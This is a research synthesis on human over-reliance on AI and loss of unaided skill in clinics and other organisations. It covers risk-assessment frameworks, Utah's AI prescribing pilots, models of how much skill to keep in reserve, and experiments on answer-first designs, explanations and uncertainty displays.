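In the clinic example, over-reliance is part of vulnerability because it makes operators less likely to stop an AI mistake from reaching the patient. Other researchers classify it differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists over-reliance as one of 24 risks, alongside cyberattacks and fraud. Hendrycks and Mazeika's speculative hazards include "enfeeblement", a society-wide form of deskilling in which people lose know-how by delegating more and more important functions to machines.

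Researchers also disagree about who or what is vulnerable. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines vulnerabilities as internal weaknesses of the AI system and hazards as sources of harm outside it. Under this definition, software that overlooks small tumours has a vulnerability, whereas in the clinic example the same flaw is the source of the hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika also place some vulnerability in the AI, since they say that robustness research, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability.

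The disagreement partly reflects different purposes. An engineer protecting a system from bad data will look for its weaknesses. A government comparing many dangers from AI may find it simplest to list over-reliance as one of them. A hospital choosing between two products needs to separate the software's mistakes from how staff respond to them, so it should treat wrong advice as the hazard and over-reliance as a vulnerability.

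Any of these choices can work if the assessor states it and keeps to it. Otherwise, a hospital might count the same 20 undiagnosed patients twice, once under the hazard "over-reliance" and again under the hazard "wrong advice" with over-reliance as the vulnerability. It might also compare its "vulnerability" score with another hospital's without noticing that one describes radiologists and the other describes software. A useful statement names the source of harm, who could be harmed and who might fail to prevent it. For Clinic A, these are the AI's missed diagnoses, the 500 patients with the disease and the operators who check the results.

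### How 272 experts rated the risk

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to assess the 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The experts gave health care a median vulnerability score of 4 out of 5 ("highly vulnerable") for over-reliance. Over-reliance ranked 8th of the 24 risks when they chose the three that worried them most over the next five years, but only 20th by expected severity.

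Part of the gap may come from who answered each question. Any expert could choose any of the 24 risks as a top concern, but experts rated severity only for risks they knew well. Of these experts, 111 claimed expertise in over-reliance. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may stand out more to people outside the field, or that experts worry about things the severity scale doesn't capture well.

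The severity scale may also suit sudden disasters better than slow losses. Its highest level includes more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. It is easy to imagine a single cyberattack doing this much damage, whereas over-reliance is more likely to cause many separate mistakes that nobody adds up. One expert wrote that over-reliance "evolves silently" and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. Another argued that generative AI is so often nearly right that people "lose their sense of suspicion". Even assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, so a low rank doesn't mean that they dismissed the risk.

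These numbers provide little information about operators in particular, because the study's category covers anyone who trusts or depends on AI inappropriately, including people who become emotionally attached to a chatbot. Part of deskilling falls under another category, loss of human agency. The vulnerability score also can't be used in the formula as it is. Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability as exposure combined with sensitivity to harm, so multiplying it by a separate figure for exposure would count exposure twice.

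The ratings are also opinions, not measured frequencies. The experts specialised in AI risk and had no established record of accurate forecasting. Some had volunteered for the study, so they may have been more worried than AI experts in general. Most came from Europe or North America. A hospital can take the study as a reason to examine over-reliance, but can't use it to estimate how many of its patients are at risk.

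### How Utah limits exposure

One way to manage an uncertain hazard is to expose only a few people to it at first. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot will last one year and covers only treatments that patients apply to the skin.

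*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and after that they check a weekly sample. Only the first stage is decision support in the usual sense, because in the later two the patient can receive the prescription before any physician has seen it.

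The restrictions affect all three components. The time limit and the small early groups reduce exposure. Allowing only topical acne treatments reduces the hazard, since a mistake with one is likely to do less harm than a mistake with a drug such as a heart medication. Physician approval reduces vulnerability if the physicians really examine each case. If they become complacent, the absence of reported errors will be weak evidence that the AI is safe.

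Small groups are also unlikely to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 patients, the chance that at least one occurs among n patients is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance that this error appears at least once is about 10% in the first 100 patients and 39% in the first 500. Even if physicians catch every error, the pilot will probably reach its least supervised stage before anyone has seen this one. The early stages are much better at finding common problems, since an error that affects one patient in 20 is almost certain to appear among the first 100.

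Utah had already tried this approach with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. That pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 22% chance of appearing in the first group and a 71% chance by the end of the second. More review makes sense for this pilot because it covers many more drugs and some of the conditions are dangerous if treatment goes wrong.

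In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to TechTarget, the department stressed that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation and that the AI could not handle controlled substances, change treatments or start new ones. Less than six months later, the state allowed Nolla's AI to start new treatments, though only for acne.

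TechTarget also reports that Michelle Mello, the health policy scholar who wrote the commentary, is concerned that Doctronic's contract does not make clear how far the company is accountable if prescribing errors injure patients. This affects patients' ability to recover, since compensation can pay for treatment and lost income. Limiting exposure does not help the few patients harmed during the trial to recover.

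The Utah Department of Commerce says that such agreements do not endorse a product and that a controlled 12-month test lets the state collect data before it makes policy. Zanotti and colleagues recommend much the same strategy for new AI systems in general. They note that a small, controlled trial puts fewer people at risk and makes problems easier to spot, but resembles widespread use less closely than a larger one does. They conclude that monitoring has to continue after the trial.

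### Barriers instead of components

Industries that handle dangerous materials often analyse safety barriers instead, meaning the equipment and human tasks that prevent an accident or limit its effects. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by employees of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, applies this method to AI. It arranges the barriers in a "bow-tie" diagram, with the unwanted event in the middle, barriers that could prevent it on the left, and barriers that could limit the damage on the right.

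For a radiology department, the event at the centre of the diagram might be a normal report for a patient with a tumour. The safeguards on the left could prevent that mistake. They are the software's warning, the radiologist's own reading and the comparison with last year's film. The safeguards on the right could catch it afterwards. They are a second reading of some films and a GP who sends the patient back if a cough persists. The diagram shows where each safeguard acts, which a single figure for vulnerability does not show.

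Ringstad and colleagues point out that AI can be a barrier itself or can change how well other barriers work. An AI label on an X-ray is a barrier and also affects how well the radiologist reads the film. A department that counts the software and the radiologist as two independent barriers will therefore overestimate its safety. In Clinic B, operators working alone miss 40% of diseased patients and the AI misses 4%. If the two failed independently, only 1.6% of diseased patients, or eight out of 500, would go undiagnosed, but the clinic misses 18 out of 500.

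Ringstad and colleagues also criticise existing approaches to AI risk for assuming that meaningful human oversight is possible and therefore relying too much on people as the last barrier. They classify over-reliance as a problem of interaction between people and AI, and deskilling as an organisational problem alongside poor training and unclear roles. This distinction is useful for deciding who should act, because a change to the display might reduce over-reliance, but only managers can set aside time for practice.

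One paper finds the EU AI Act's idea of risk a poor fit for the industry it studies, because the Act focuses more on threats to social and human values than on major accidents. The paper's own framework still lacks practical tools, and the paper doesn't test it on a real installation. The framework can be combined with estimates of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For example, a hospital could draw the barriers first, then estimate how often each one fails and how many patients pass through it.

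### When one component changes another

The clinic example shows a basic weakness in the three-component method. Clinic A would reduce the hazard by buying a better AI, but this could increase its vulnerability and, over time, reduce its capacity. An assessor who changes only one number will get the wrong answer. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a highly reliable AI combined with untrained, inattentive operators produces an unintended culture of complacency.

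Flehmig and colleagues argue that standard risk equations, including a later version by Hendrycks, leave out how well operators, AI and the organisation work together. The later version adds up the risks from separate hazardous events:

risk = Σ (probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability).

They start instead from an older definition by Kaplan and Garrick, in which risk is a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and consequences. Clinic A's list might include "the AI and the operator both miss the disease" and "the operator misses it during an outage". Unlike the formula with a single division sign, this list keeps the two groups of undiagnosed patients separate.

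Flehmig and colleagues add to this list a variable called socio-technical alignment, which can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 means that the AI, the operators and the organisation work well together, which reduces risk, while a value above 1 means that they work badly together, which increases it. An organisation might estimate the value from how transparent the AI is, how competent the operators are and how strong the safety culture is.

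Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers then add two safeguards, one that monitors the AI and one that checks its input data. A traditional analysis would normally conclude that risk falls because the AI fails less often, but Flehmig and colleagues argue that the safeguards also complicate the operators' job. If the AI warns of a leak and the monitor flags the AI as unreliable, operators need to know which to trust, and without new procedures and training they may hesitate.

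The argument shows that extra safeguards can increase risk, but not how often they do, since the comparison uses no accident data or tests with operators. Nobody has established how to score the proposed variable, or why bad cooperation should at most double the risk. Poorly trained operators would raise both this variable and the ordinary estimate of vulnerability, so the assessor could again count the same problem twice. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that their example does not validate the variable, and that traditional equations can include such effects indirectly. A simpler solution for a clinic is to remeasure its operators' catch rate after every major change to the AI or the workflow.

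Few organisations seem to look for risks that their own safeguards create. Xia and colleagues examined 16 frameworks that governments, companies and other organisations were using in 2022 to assess AI risk. None clearly named the risk components it considered. When the researchers sorted the frameworks' questions by component, they found that all 16 frameworks covered vulnerability and 15 covered hazard and exposure. Only two mentioned risks that remain after a safeguard is applied or that result from it, both briefly. Some of the frameworks may have improved since then.

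### Too little data for precise estimates

A clinic rarely has enough cases to estimate the components well. Clinic B's operators caught two of the AI's 20 mistakes, but their true catch rate could plausibly be from 3% to 30%. At 20 mistakes a year, that would leave between 14 and 19 patients undiagnosed. Clinic A's figure of 20 is just as uncertain, so nobody could tell from one year's results which clinic was safer. Missed diagnoses that are discovered late or never would add to the uncertainty.

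Before a clinic introduces an AI, it may know how accurate the system was in tests, but it can only guess how its own operators will respond. Afterwards, it can measure their response, but it no longer knows how they would have performed if they had never used the AI. Zanotti and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with assessing new technologies before and after their introduction.

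Organisations often fill the gaps with questionnaires. Xia and colleagues found that the frameworks they studied relied mainly on subjective answers to lists of questions, which can reflect the assessor's own biases. For example, a manager who chose the software may honestly believe that staff check it carefully. An assessment should therefore show which figures are measured and which are guessed, and test whether changing the guesses changes the conclusion. In the clinic example, the conclusion would change if Clinic B's operators missed 25% of patients during the outage instead of 40%, because the clinic would then miss about 22 patients over the year, fewer than Clinic A.

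### Harms that appear only at scale

Some harms are too small for one clinic to notice, even if it examines its own records carefully. Clinic B misses about two more patients than Clinic A in a year with an outage, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 1,000 clinics like Clinic B, the difference would be almost 2,000 patients.

Widespread use also changes the components themselves. During an outage, a single clinic can send its patients to a neighbour. If 1,000 clinics depend on the same supplier, they may all lose the AI at once, with about 385,000 patients to see in two weeks. No clinic would have time to take another's patients, though each may have counted on the others as backup. Second opinions become less useful for a similar reason. If the software misses a patient's tumour at one hospital, the patient may go to another that uses the same software, and the second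 radiologist would see the same wrong label.

Loss of skill can become harder to repair as more clinics rely on the AI. A clinic whose operators have lost practice can hire people trained elsewhere, but only while other clinics still train people to work without the AI. A pilot study of a few hundred patients can't detect this problem, because the physicians who review the AI's prescriptions trained before it was introduced. Zanotti and colleagues warn that risks like these may remain hidden until a system is widely used. A health ministry that combines results from many hospitals could detect them earlier than any single hospital, if the hospitals all measure unaided performance and missed errors in the same way.

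## How much unaided skill must an organisation keep?

Practice preserves unaided skill, but staff could use that time to do more work with the AI. An organisation therefore has to decide how much time to give to skills that it may need only when the system fails. UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes a company that discovered too late that it had kept too little skill. Its accountants had relied for years on software that tracked the depreciation of fixed assets. A client then found errors in reports the team had prepared manually, and the company had to pay the software's supplier to correct them. The software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, but AI raises the same problem.

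### Skill as an investment

Gan and Gan also use their imaginary organisation, whose reviewers look for errors with an automated checker, to model how much skill is worth keeping. The reviewers have up to three sources of evidence: basic information that anyone could use, their own skill and the checker. The model measures each source in squared d′ (d′ is the sensitivity index) and adds them together. With more evidence, reviewers detect more errors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%.

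Skill fades but can be rebuilt:

skill next period = share that survives × skill now + skill added by practice and training.

In the main simulation, 85% of skill survives each period. Practice slows work because it is done by hand, and training costs money. The organisation chooses the amounts of practice and training that minimise the combined burden of lost time, training costs and expected harm from missed errors. It foresees the loss of skill, so low skill in the model does not come from complacency.

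Extra skill improves error detection less when the checker already provides a lot of evidence. Suppose training raises the reviewers' skill from 2 units to 3. By the model's formula, the share of errors they detect without a checker rises from 44% to 56%. With the weakest of three checkers that Gan and Gan compare, it rises from 68% to 76%, and with the strongest, only from 99.6% to 99.7%. An organisation with the strongest checker therefore gains almost nothing from the training on an ordinary day. The training would help a lot during an outage, but outages are uncommon, so the organisation gives that benefit less weight and trains less.

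### Better checking, weaker fallback

The simulation follows three organisations that differ only in their checker. Each has gone a long time without an outage when its checker fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with checker | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
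| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker keeps a little training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, the organisation's reviewers detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people untrained for the task would find. They start rebuilding their skill at once, and after ten periods the gap between the strongest-checker and weakest-checker organisations has narrowed from more than 53 percentage points to about 6. How much the gap matters depends on the length of a period, which is not specified in the model. Ten periods could be ten weeks or, if a period is three months, two and a half years.

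The strongest checker still gives the best results overall. In a long simulation where the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of all errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During outages, however, it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0%. The overall figures assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is available, but a faulty software update, for example, could disable the checker and introduce new errors at once. If errors were three times as common during outages and neither organisation changed its training, the one with the weakest checker would miss slightly fewer errors overall.

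Gan and Gan chose the costs and rates for illustration rather than measuring them. The simulation shows that a sensible organisation could end up with a weak fallback, but it can't predict how weak a real hospital's fallback would be.

### How large the reserve must be

An organisation that promises to retrain its staff after a failure still needs enough existing skill to last until the training takes effect. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. Existing skill then has to cover the decision at the start of the outage and the next three.

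If the organisation starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left for the fourth decision, it must start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

Its skill then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1. In general,

starting skill = required skill / (share that survives)^(L − 1),

where L is the number of periods before new training counts. The reserve grows quickly with the wait. If training took twelve periods to count, the organisation would need to start with about 3.2. If it took four periods but skill faded by 20% each period, it would need 1.95.

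The loss also reduces error detection. In the earlier simulation, the organisation with the intermediate checker has just enough skill to detect half of all errors when the checker fails. If it lost 10% of that skill each period and could not replace it, it would detect about 41% of errors by the fourth decision.

Training already under way reduces the reserve an organisation needs. If trainees who started earlier add 0.1 each period, they exactly replace the loss from a stock of 1, so the organisation needs no extra reserve. It also needs a smaller reserve if working by hand during the outage keeps people in practice, or if the outage ends early.

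The 10% loss is also an assumption. An organisation would have to estimate its own rate of loss from repeated skill tests, and could use the time trainees take to become competent as a cautious estimate of the wait.

### Lowest expected cost or a guaranteed minimum

How much unaided skill an organisation must keep depends on whether it weighs expected harm against the cost of practice or guarantees a minimum level of detection during a failure. Suppose an outage would cause ten extra missed diagnoses in a department that is out of practice. If the chance of an outage is 50% a year, the expected harm is five missed diagnoses a year. If the chance is 1%, it is 0.1, and the department has much less reason to pay for practice, although an outage would still cause ten extra missed diagnoses if it happened. A minimum standard, such as detecting at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails,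 requires the same skill in both cases.

Gan and Gan calculate that this standard would add no cost with the weakest and intermediate checkers, because the organisation already keeps enough skill to meet it in order to save money. With the strongest checker, the standard raises total costs by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. In this example, that is still a third less than the 1.203 the organisation would pay with the intermediate checker. A stricter standard costs more, since detecting 90% of errors without the checker takes about 3.4 times as much skill as detecting 50%.

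With a minimum standard, an organisation also doesn't need to estimate how likely a rare failure is, which it can seldom do from its own records. However, somebody must choose the level, and setting it too high wastes money on skill that may never be needed.

An organisation that bears only part of the harm from its errors has even less reason to maintain skill. If a hospital misses a tumour, for example, the patient suffers most of the harm. In the simulation, when an organisation uses the intermediate checker and bears 30% of the harm, it keeps less than a quarter of the skill it would keep if it bore all the harm. The organisation then detects 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%. Making organisations liable for more of the harm would reduce this gap, but it wouldn't guarantee a minimum level of skill, because the organisation in the table that detects only 21.5% of errors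 already bears all the harm.

Average availability is also a poor guide to how much skill is needed, because it doesn't show how long outages last. Two checkers may each be unavailable 20% of the time, one in unpredictable single periods and the other in long outages. When outages are long, operators who start training on the first day are likely to benefit from the skill before the checker returns, so skill is worth more during an outage than before it.

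### What would make the result fail

The central result, that a better checker leads an organisation to keep less skill, depends on the checker replacing some of what skilled people contribute. Some tools make expertise more valuable instead. If software outlines faint shadows that only a skilled radiologist can tell apart from scars, better software could give the hospital a reason to do more training. A hospital can test for this by comparing staff results with and without the software. If the software improves the results of skilled staff more than those of weaker staff, the model may not apply.

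The result can also fail when reviewers must keep false alarms below about 2.3%. A little evidence may then not be enough to justify flagging a case, and more evidence from any source can help a lot. A better checker may therefore make extra skill more useful as long as fewer than half of errors are detected. The result still holds if the checker, combined only with basic information, already detects at least half of all errors.

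Some skills may also survive with little practice. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), which presents another model of skill loss, draws on studies of highly trained experts who keep their skill despite using a tool almost constantly. Abacus experts, for example, can still calculate without an abacus by picturing one. Less practised people may fare worse. Pilots who seldom fly by hand can lose confidence, choose automation more often and so lose more skill.

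Cheap and effective training would also weaken the result, because an organisation could then afford to replace lost practice. If reviewers and the checker tend to miss the same errors, the evidence from the two can't simply be added together, and the model's figures are wrong.

The model covers only failures that everybody has noticed. It leaves out automation bias, and it assumes that nobody times errors to coincide with an outage. The reserve calculation is more robust than the central result because it doesn't depend on why an organisation has little skill when the outage begins.

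### Which workers should keep practising?

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) study a firm that decides how much to involve each worker in tasks an AI could do alone. They focus on workers who are less productive than the AI when it works but must take over when it fails. Involving these workers reduces output today but preserves their skill for later.

The model separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). If workers can't move to another employer, the firm involves them less as the AI becomes more reliable, but future gains in capability don't affect how much it involves them. In Gan and Gan's model, a checker that gives better information reduces investment in skill even if it fails as often as before. The results differ because Gan and Gan's reviewers add useful evidence while the checker works,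 whereas the firm in the first model values its workers' future skill only for times when the AI fails.

Greater reliability also makes skill harder to maintain, because workers get less practice in taking over. The share of the work that must go through a worker to keep skill constant is

erosion rate / (learning rate × probability of failure + erosion rate).

With an erosion rate of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.5, that share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time.

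When workers cannot change employers, the firm involves its least-skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and it needs them only to become adequate substitutes for the AI. The pattern can reverse when workers can move. If all firms pay the same wages, they can attract people by offering jobs that build skill, and they gain most by offering these jobs to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI.

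Worker mobility can also discourage training, because a firm may pay for skill that another firm then uses. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, two identical firms end up with opposite policies. One involves its workers fully, while the other doesn't involve them at all, benefits when skilled workers move, and earns about 4% more.

This model also relies on invented figures. It assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, so it can't show whether those workers would lose it.

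### Will workers bother to check?

In a 2026 working paper, James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor examine what happens when employees decide for themselves whether to check the AI. Shumsky and Taylor explain the paper in the Tuck School of Business podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. People check an AI's work when it is predictably bad and don't need to when it is perfect. The danger lies between these extremes, where people are tempted to pass on an output unchecked because they don't bear the full consequences of a mistake. Over time, they also lose the skill to spot mistakes.

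In this middle range, a better AI can reduce a firm's profits, because the firm has to pay more to keep people attentive. Suppose an employee values the effort of checking an output at $2, and the firm pays a bonus for each error found. If every check of a wrong output reveals the error, the bonus has to be $200 to make checking worthwhile when one output in 100 is wrong, and $2,000 when one in 1,000 is. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a similar problem and recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check.

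Siderius and his co-authors find the greatest danger when the AI is of middling quality, while in Gan and Gan's simulation the best checker leaves people least able to work without it. The two results are compatible because people can safely stop checking an AI that is always right, but they still need to be able to work without it if it becomes unavailable.

The best policy also depends on the work. For simple, low-value tasks, such as call-centre work, a firm may rely on AI with little oversight. For complex tasks, according to the podcast, firms employ either mostly non-experts who rely on the AI or experts who stay fully engaged. Making skills easier to relearn can backfire, because people may pay less attention if they think they can catch up later.

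### The case for letting some skills go

Keeping every old skill would waste time that staff could spend on patients or on learning something more useful. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved enough for surgeons to handle many of these complications without open surgery.

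Chehade's account is a recollection, and he gives no figures for how often surgeons still need the older technique. But it suggests that an organisation can safely let a skill go once the new tools also handle the emergencies for which people kept it. Surgeons could eventually use the new instruments in many of those emergencies, as well as in routine operations. Until then, a patient with a serious complication still needed somebody who could operate the old way. Similarly, radiologists still need to be able to read X-rays unaided even if software reads ordinary ones better than they do, because the software is no help when it is down.

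An organisation may also be able to give up part of a skill. A pathologist who no longer counts tumour cells quickly by hand may still need to recognise when the software's count is badly wrong. Gan and Gan note that simulations or exercises could preserve the ability to detect errors without all the routine work through which people first learned it. This has to be tested for each task.

### Would help arrive in time?

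Whether an organisation can let a skill lapse depends on what else would protect people if the AI failed. Gan and Gan conclude that an organisation may need little or no reserve of human skill if a second check is good enough, if the organisation can safely delay the decision, or if independent experts would arrive before the next important decision.

A backup system reduces the skill that staff need. In the simulation, detecting half of all errors without the checker takes 2.46 units of skill. A backup that supplies 1.5 units of evidence would reduce this to 0.96. But the backup must work when the main system fails, so two products that depend on the same data centre may offer little protection.

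Only some decisions can be delayed. A routine screening X-ray can usually wait a few days, but a brain scan for a suspected stroke can't. If a complete stop is impossible, reviewers can hold back more doubtful cases. The organisation with the strongest checker could raise its detection rate at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting 200 false alarms in every 1,000 error-free cases instead of 50.

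Outside help must arrive before the harm occurs. The accountants' company got help from its supplier only after a client had found the errors. In the reserve calculation, the starting skill needed falls from 1.372 to 1.111 if qualified help arrives after two periods instead of four.

The helpers must also have kept their own skill. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) treats professional expertise as a shared resource that AI could stop from renewing itself.

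The amount of unaided skill needed can therefore differ within one hospital. A screening service may need to keep only a little if it can postpone its films for a week or send them to radiologists who regularly read without AI. An emergency department that has nobody else to read a brain scan overnight needs a doctor on duty who can read it unaided.

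## What reduces over-reliance and skill loss, and what do rules require?

A doctor who can read a brain scan unaided may still accept a wrong result from software, so over-reliance and skill loss need different safeguards. Researchers have tested many ways to make people question a system's output, mostly in single sessions. They have tested far fewer ways to preserve a skill over months or years, although regulators already require reactor operators and airline pilots to practice regularly.

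### Asking for the person's answer first

People who see the AI's answer first tend to anchor on it, so one remedy is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Other such designs make users wait, complete a checklist or ask for the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions on 199 people and found that they reduced over-reliance. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. On average, people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who are motivated to make a mental effort, benefited more from the designs.

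Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. Forcing designs may therefore be least effective for the people least inclined to check the AI's recommendations.

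Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people in Germany to decide whether two photographs showed the same man, much as a border guard compares a traveller with a passport. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 86 participants either saw the AI's answer from the start or answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, in which case they could change their answer.

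Participants were right 93.2% of the time when they answered first and 92.3% when the AI's answer was on the screen from the start, a difference small enough to be chance. Answering first reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 2.1% of all decisions to 0.9%. However, in another 1.9% of decisions, the participant and the AI independently made the same mistake, so no advice appeared to prompt a second look. In total, participants agreed with a wrong AI result slightly more often when they answered first (2.8% of decisions, compared with 2.1%).

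When the participant and the AI disagreed, participants who were right gave up their answer about 16% of the time, and those who were wrong kept theirs about 41% of the time, according to the published percentages. Committing to an answer may have made participants more likely to keep it, whether it was right or wrong.

Letting people decide when to see advice did not improve accuracy either. In another of the experiments, 80 participants could ask for the AI's answer and asked for it on 27% of the pairs. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it. When the AI was right, people were more accurate if its answer was always on the screen.

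In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion on difficult written cases. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions, the delay was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

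The AI scored 87% alone and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the trial can't show how well answering first protects against wrong advice. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Transcripts suggested that these answers unexpectedly influenced the AI, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. This would make it less useful as a second opinion. A hospital can avoid the problem by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

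### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation helps people catch an AI's mistake when checking the AI's answer with it takes less effort than solving the problem alone. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only in this case. For example, software that outlines a suspicious shadow makes a false alarm quicker to check, because the radiologist knows where to look. When the software labels a film "Normal", it has nothing to outline, so the radiologist still has to search the whole film.

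When advice is hard to check, an explanation may make people accept more of it, whether right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people override wrong advice. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

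Explanations can mislead because a language model can often produce a plausible argument for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. How far a convincing explanation should change someone's mind depends on how much more often right answers come with one:

odds that the answer is right, after the explanation = odds before × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation / share of wrong answers with one)

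Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, seeing such an explanation multiplies the odds by 90/80, or 1.125, which raises them to 4.5 to 1. The reader's confidence should therefore rise only from 80% to about 82%, and a reader who becomes almost certain has given the explanation far too much weight.

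Citations can be more informative. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. The study's percentages imply that, by majority vote, at least one source supported 143 of the AI's 168 correct answers (85%) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%). Correct answers were thus about 1.9 times as likely to have a supporting source, so finding one should have raised a physician's confidence in the AI's answer from 88% to 93%. Believing a cited answer was reasonable on average, but nearly half of the wrong answers also seemed to have support, which helps explain why physicians so often gave up a correct answer when a citation appeared to back a wrong one.

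Sources seem to help most when they expose a mistake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Source citations, and contradictions within wrong explanations, were associated with less over-reliance. A genuine source that doesn't quite support the claim is harder to catch than a contradiction because it takes careful reading.

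Explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Participants who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answers and 60% for the AI alone. Explanations written by experts helped less (55.5%). Participants given the language model's explanations also corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, more than any other group. The task may explain the difference from other studies, because a reader can find a faulty step in a logical argument on the page, while an explanation of an X-ray refers to an image the reader still has to interpret.

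Some designers show only part of a solution so that users have to do some of the work. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which users relied on wrong answers less when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but least when they saw the complete solution.

### Displaying uncertainty

A system can also show how likely its answer is to be right. In the LSAT experiment, seeing these probabilities did not help participants, who answered 47.0% of the questions correctly. A probability may lead people to recheck an answer, but it doesn't show them where the mistake is.

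Kokje and colleagues tested showing people a percentage for how similar the two faces were. In an experiment with 77 participants, those who could choose to see the percentage did so for 13% of the pairs, apparently when they already doubted the AI's answer. After seeing it, they followed the AI's advice less often, even when the advice was correct. The percentage did not improve their overall accuracy.

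The best result for doctors comes from Qazi and colleagues' trial of 72 physicians, in which information about the AI's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. The intervention group first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, they also saw a numerical rating of the AI's recommendation and a traffic-light signal, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. The trial tested all of this together, so it can't show which part worked.

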